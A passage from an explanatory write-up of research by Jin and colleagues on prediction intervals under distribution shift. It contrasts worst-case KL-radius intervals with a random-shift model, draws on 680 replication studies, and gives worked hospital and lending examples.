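| Worst conditional shift within a KL radius | Target reached | Very wide |
| Conditional shift no larger than covariate shift | Target reached in most cases | Much narrower than the worst case |
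| Ratio of the two shifts similar to that in earlier studies | Close to the target | Much narrower than the worst case |

The assumption of no shift failed even in the Pipeline project, where the organisers had chosen sites whose results they expected to agree. Reweighting by recorded characteristics did not reliably move the estimates closer to the target's result, and it sometimes lowered coverage because the intervals understated the remaining uncertainty.

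The fourth interval starts from the reweighted estimate $\hat\theta_w$ and adds an allowance on each side:

$$\hat\theta_w\ \pm\ t_X\cdot\mathrm{sd}_P(\phi-\phi_P(X)).$$

In the frailty example, reweighting by age predicts an error of 7.5%. The allowance is $0.51\times22.7=11.7$ points, so the upper limit is 19.2%, above the true error of 12.8%. The formula also applies to a model's loss, but the 680 studies measured responses and treatment effects, so they are not direct evidence about model errors.

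The fifth interval replaces the fixed limits of $-1$ and $1$ on the signed ratio with limits learned from other studies. Jin and colleagues tried this for new hypotheses at the same sites, for new sites, and for new hypotheses at new sites. The results were similar in all three, and the intervals were nearly as narrow as those calculated with full knowledge of the ratios. This test is more convincing than the test of the fixed limits because it used studies that had not been used to set the learned limits. Jin and colleagues tested the fixed limits on the same 680 studies in which they had found that the ratio rarely exceeded 1.

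### Why the worst-case intervals were wide

The worst-case method needs a KL radius for the conditional shift. In the first comparison, Jin and colleagues estimated the divergence between every pair of sites for a hypothesis and used the 99th percentile as the radius. They acknowledge that nobody could do this for a real prediction, because it requires outcomes from the target. In the second comparison, they took the radius from earlier hypotheses, which an analyst could do in practice. The intervals again covered the results but were much too wide.

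The intervals may be wide partly because of how Jin and colleagues chose the radius. The studies averaged about 180 participants, and it is difficult to estimate a density ratio from so few people. Taking the 99th percentile of noisy estimates tends to select the ones with the largest errors. A better estimate of the divergence might give narrower worst-case intervals. But the intervals did not account for error in the estimated radius, and Jin and colleagues point out that a rigorous version would have to be even wider.

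The more basic reason is that a worst-case set assumes every change in the data pushes the result in the same direction. The random-shift model instead lets changes push it in different directions. It divides the population into $M$ equal-sized groups, defined by both recorded characteristics $X$ and unrecorded ones $U$. Each group becomes more or less common by an independent random factor $W$, and the data come from the altered population.

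The size of this disturbance does not depend on the number of groups. For large $M$, the chi-squared divergence between the old and new populations is about $v=\mathrm{Var}(W)/\mathbb E[W]^2$. The effect on an average does depend on $M$, because increases in some groups offset decreases in others. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the loss, the two views give

$$\text{worst case: }\sqrt v\,\sigma,\qquad\text{typical random shift: at most about }\sqrt{v/M}\;\sigma.$$

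Consider a model with a 10% error rate and a shift with divergence $v=0.25$. In the worst case, the shift raises the error by 15 percentage points. If a shift with the same divergence consists of independent changes to $M=100$ groups, the error typically changes by at most 1.5 points, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt M=10$.

Jin and colleagues use this model to explain why the conditional shift tends to be the smaller of the two. Let $\psi$ be any quantity measured on each person. The difference between its sample averages at the two sites has an approximate variance of

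$$\left(\frac1{n_P}+\frac1{n_Q}\right)\mathrm{Var}_P(\psi)+\delta^2\,\mathrm{Var}_P\big(\mathbb E_P[\psi\mid X,U]\big),\qquad \delta^2=\frac vM.$$

The first term is ordinary sampling error, and the second comes from the random shift. (The paper prints the mean square of the weights where their variance belongs, which would imply a shift even if every group kept its original size.) For a recorded characteristic, the variance in the second term equals the variance in the first, so after standardisation the shift contributes the full $\delta^2$. For the part of the outcome that recorded characteristics do not explain, some of the variation is due to chance, such as who received the treatment. A change in the population does not affect that variation, so the shift contributes at most $\delta^2$.

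The model alone does not imply 95% coverage for the fixed limits. With many uncorrelated characteristics, $t_X$ is nearly constant, while $t_{Y\mid X}$ still varies from site to site like the absolute value of a normal variable. In the least favourable case, $t_{Y\mid X}$ exceeds $t_X$ 32% of the time. The higher coverage in the 680 studies is therefore an empirical finding about these two projects.

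### Random or adversarial shifts

The argument for the random-shift model is that real shifts usually have many small causes, which nobody has arranged to make a particular model fail. The two projects support this view. For each hypothesis, Jin and colleagues divided the signed conditional shift by the covariate shift, and they found that the ratios were roughly normally distributed. Many independent influences would produce this pattern. A worst-case certificate protects against adversarial shifts, which did not occur in these studies.

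The model fails when one cause affects many people in the same way. Suppose a hospital opens a specialist ward and frail patients rise from 20% to 60%, but the age mix stays the same. The error again rises from 5.6% to 12.8%. This time $t_X$ is zero apart from sampling error, so the interval shrinks to a point at 5.6%. The shift doesn't show up in the visible variables because the new admissions policy selected patients by frailty, which is hidden.

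Deliberate matching causes a similar problem. If a research team recruits participants at each site to match the source in age and sex, $t_X$ is small by design, and the interval is narrow whether or not the hidden differences are small. Behaviour can also change systematically. Loan applicants who learn which answers a lender's model scores highly will change their own to match, and the resulting errors will not cancel out.

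Jin and colleagues accept this limit and restrict their conclusions to settings similar to the replication projects, where experimenters try to keep everything the same and the remaining differences are accidental. They say the model may not apply when recruitment changes, such as from university students to middle-aged participants.

A worst-case certificate covers every target in its set, including the hospital about to use the model. Even where a 95% prediction interval applies, it may miss one site in twenty, and the method does not identify which one. To rely on the interval, a regulator who cares about the worst hospital would need a higher confidence level and would have to trust that the normal-looking pattern holds in the tail, where there are few sites to check it.

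The choice between the two approaches therefore depends on how many independent causes a shift has, which an evaluator can often investigate. Someone who knows the new hospital can say whether it uses another scanner, admits patients under different rules or records diagnoses differently. Each of these is a single large cause that needs its own adjustment or a worst-case allowance. The random-shift interval can then cover the many small differences that remain. Jin and colleagues suggest a similar combination of a controlled, possibly large covariate shift and random deviations, but they leave the methods to future research.
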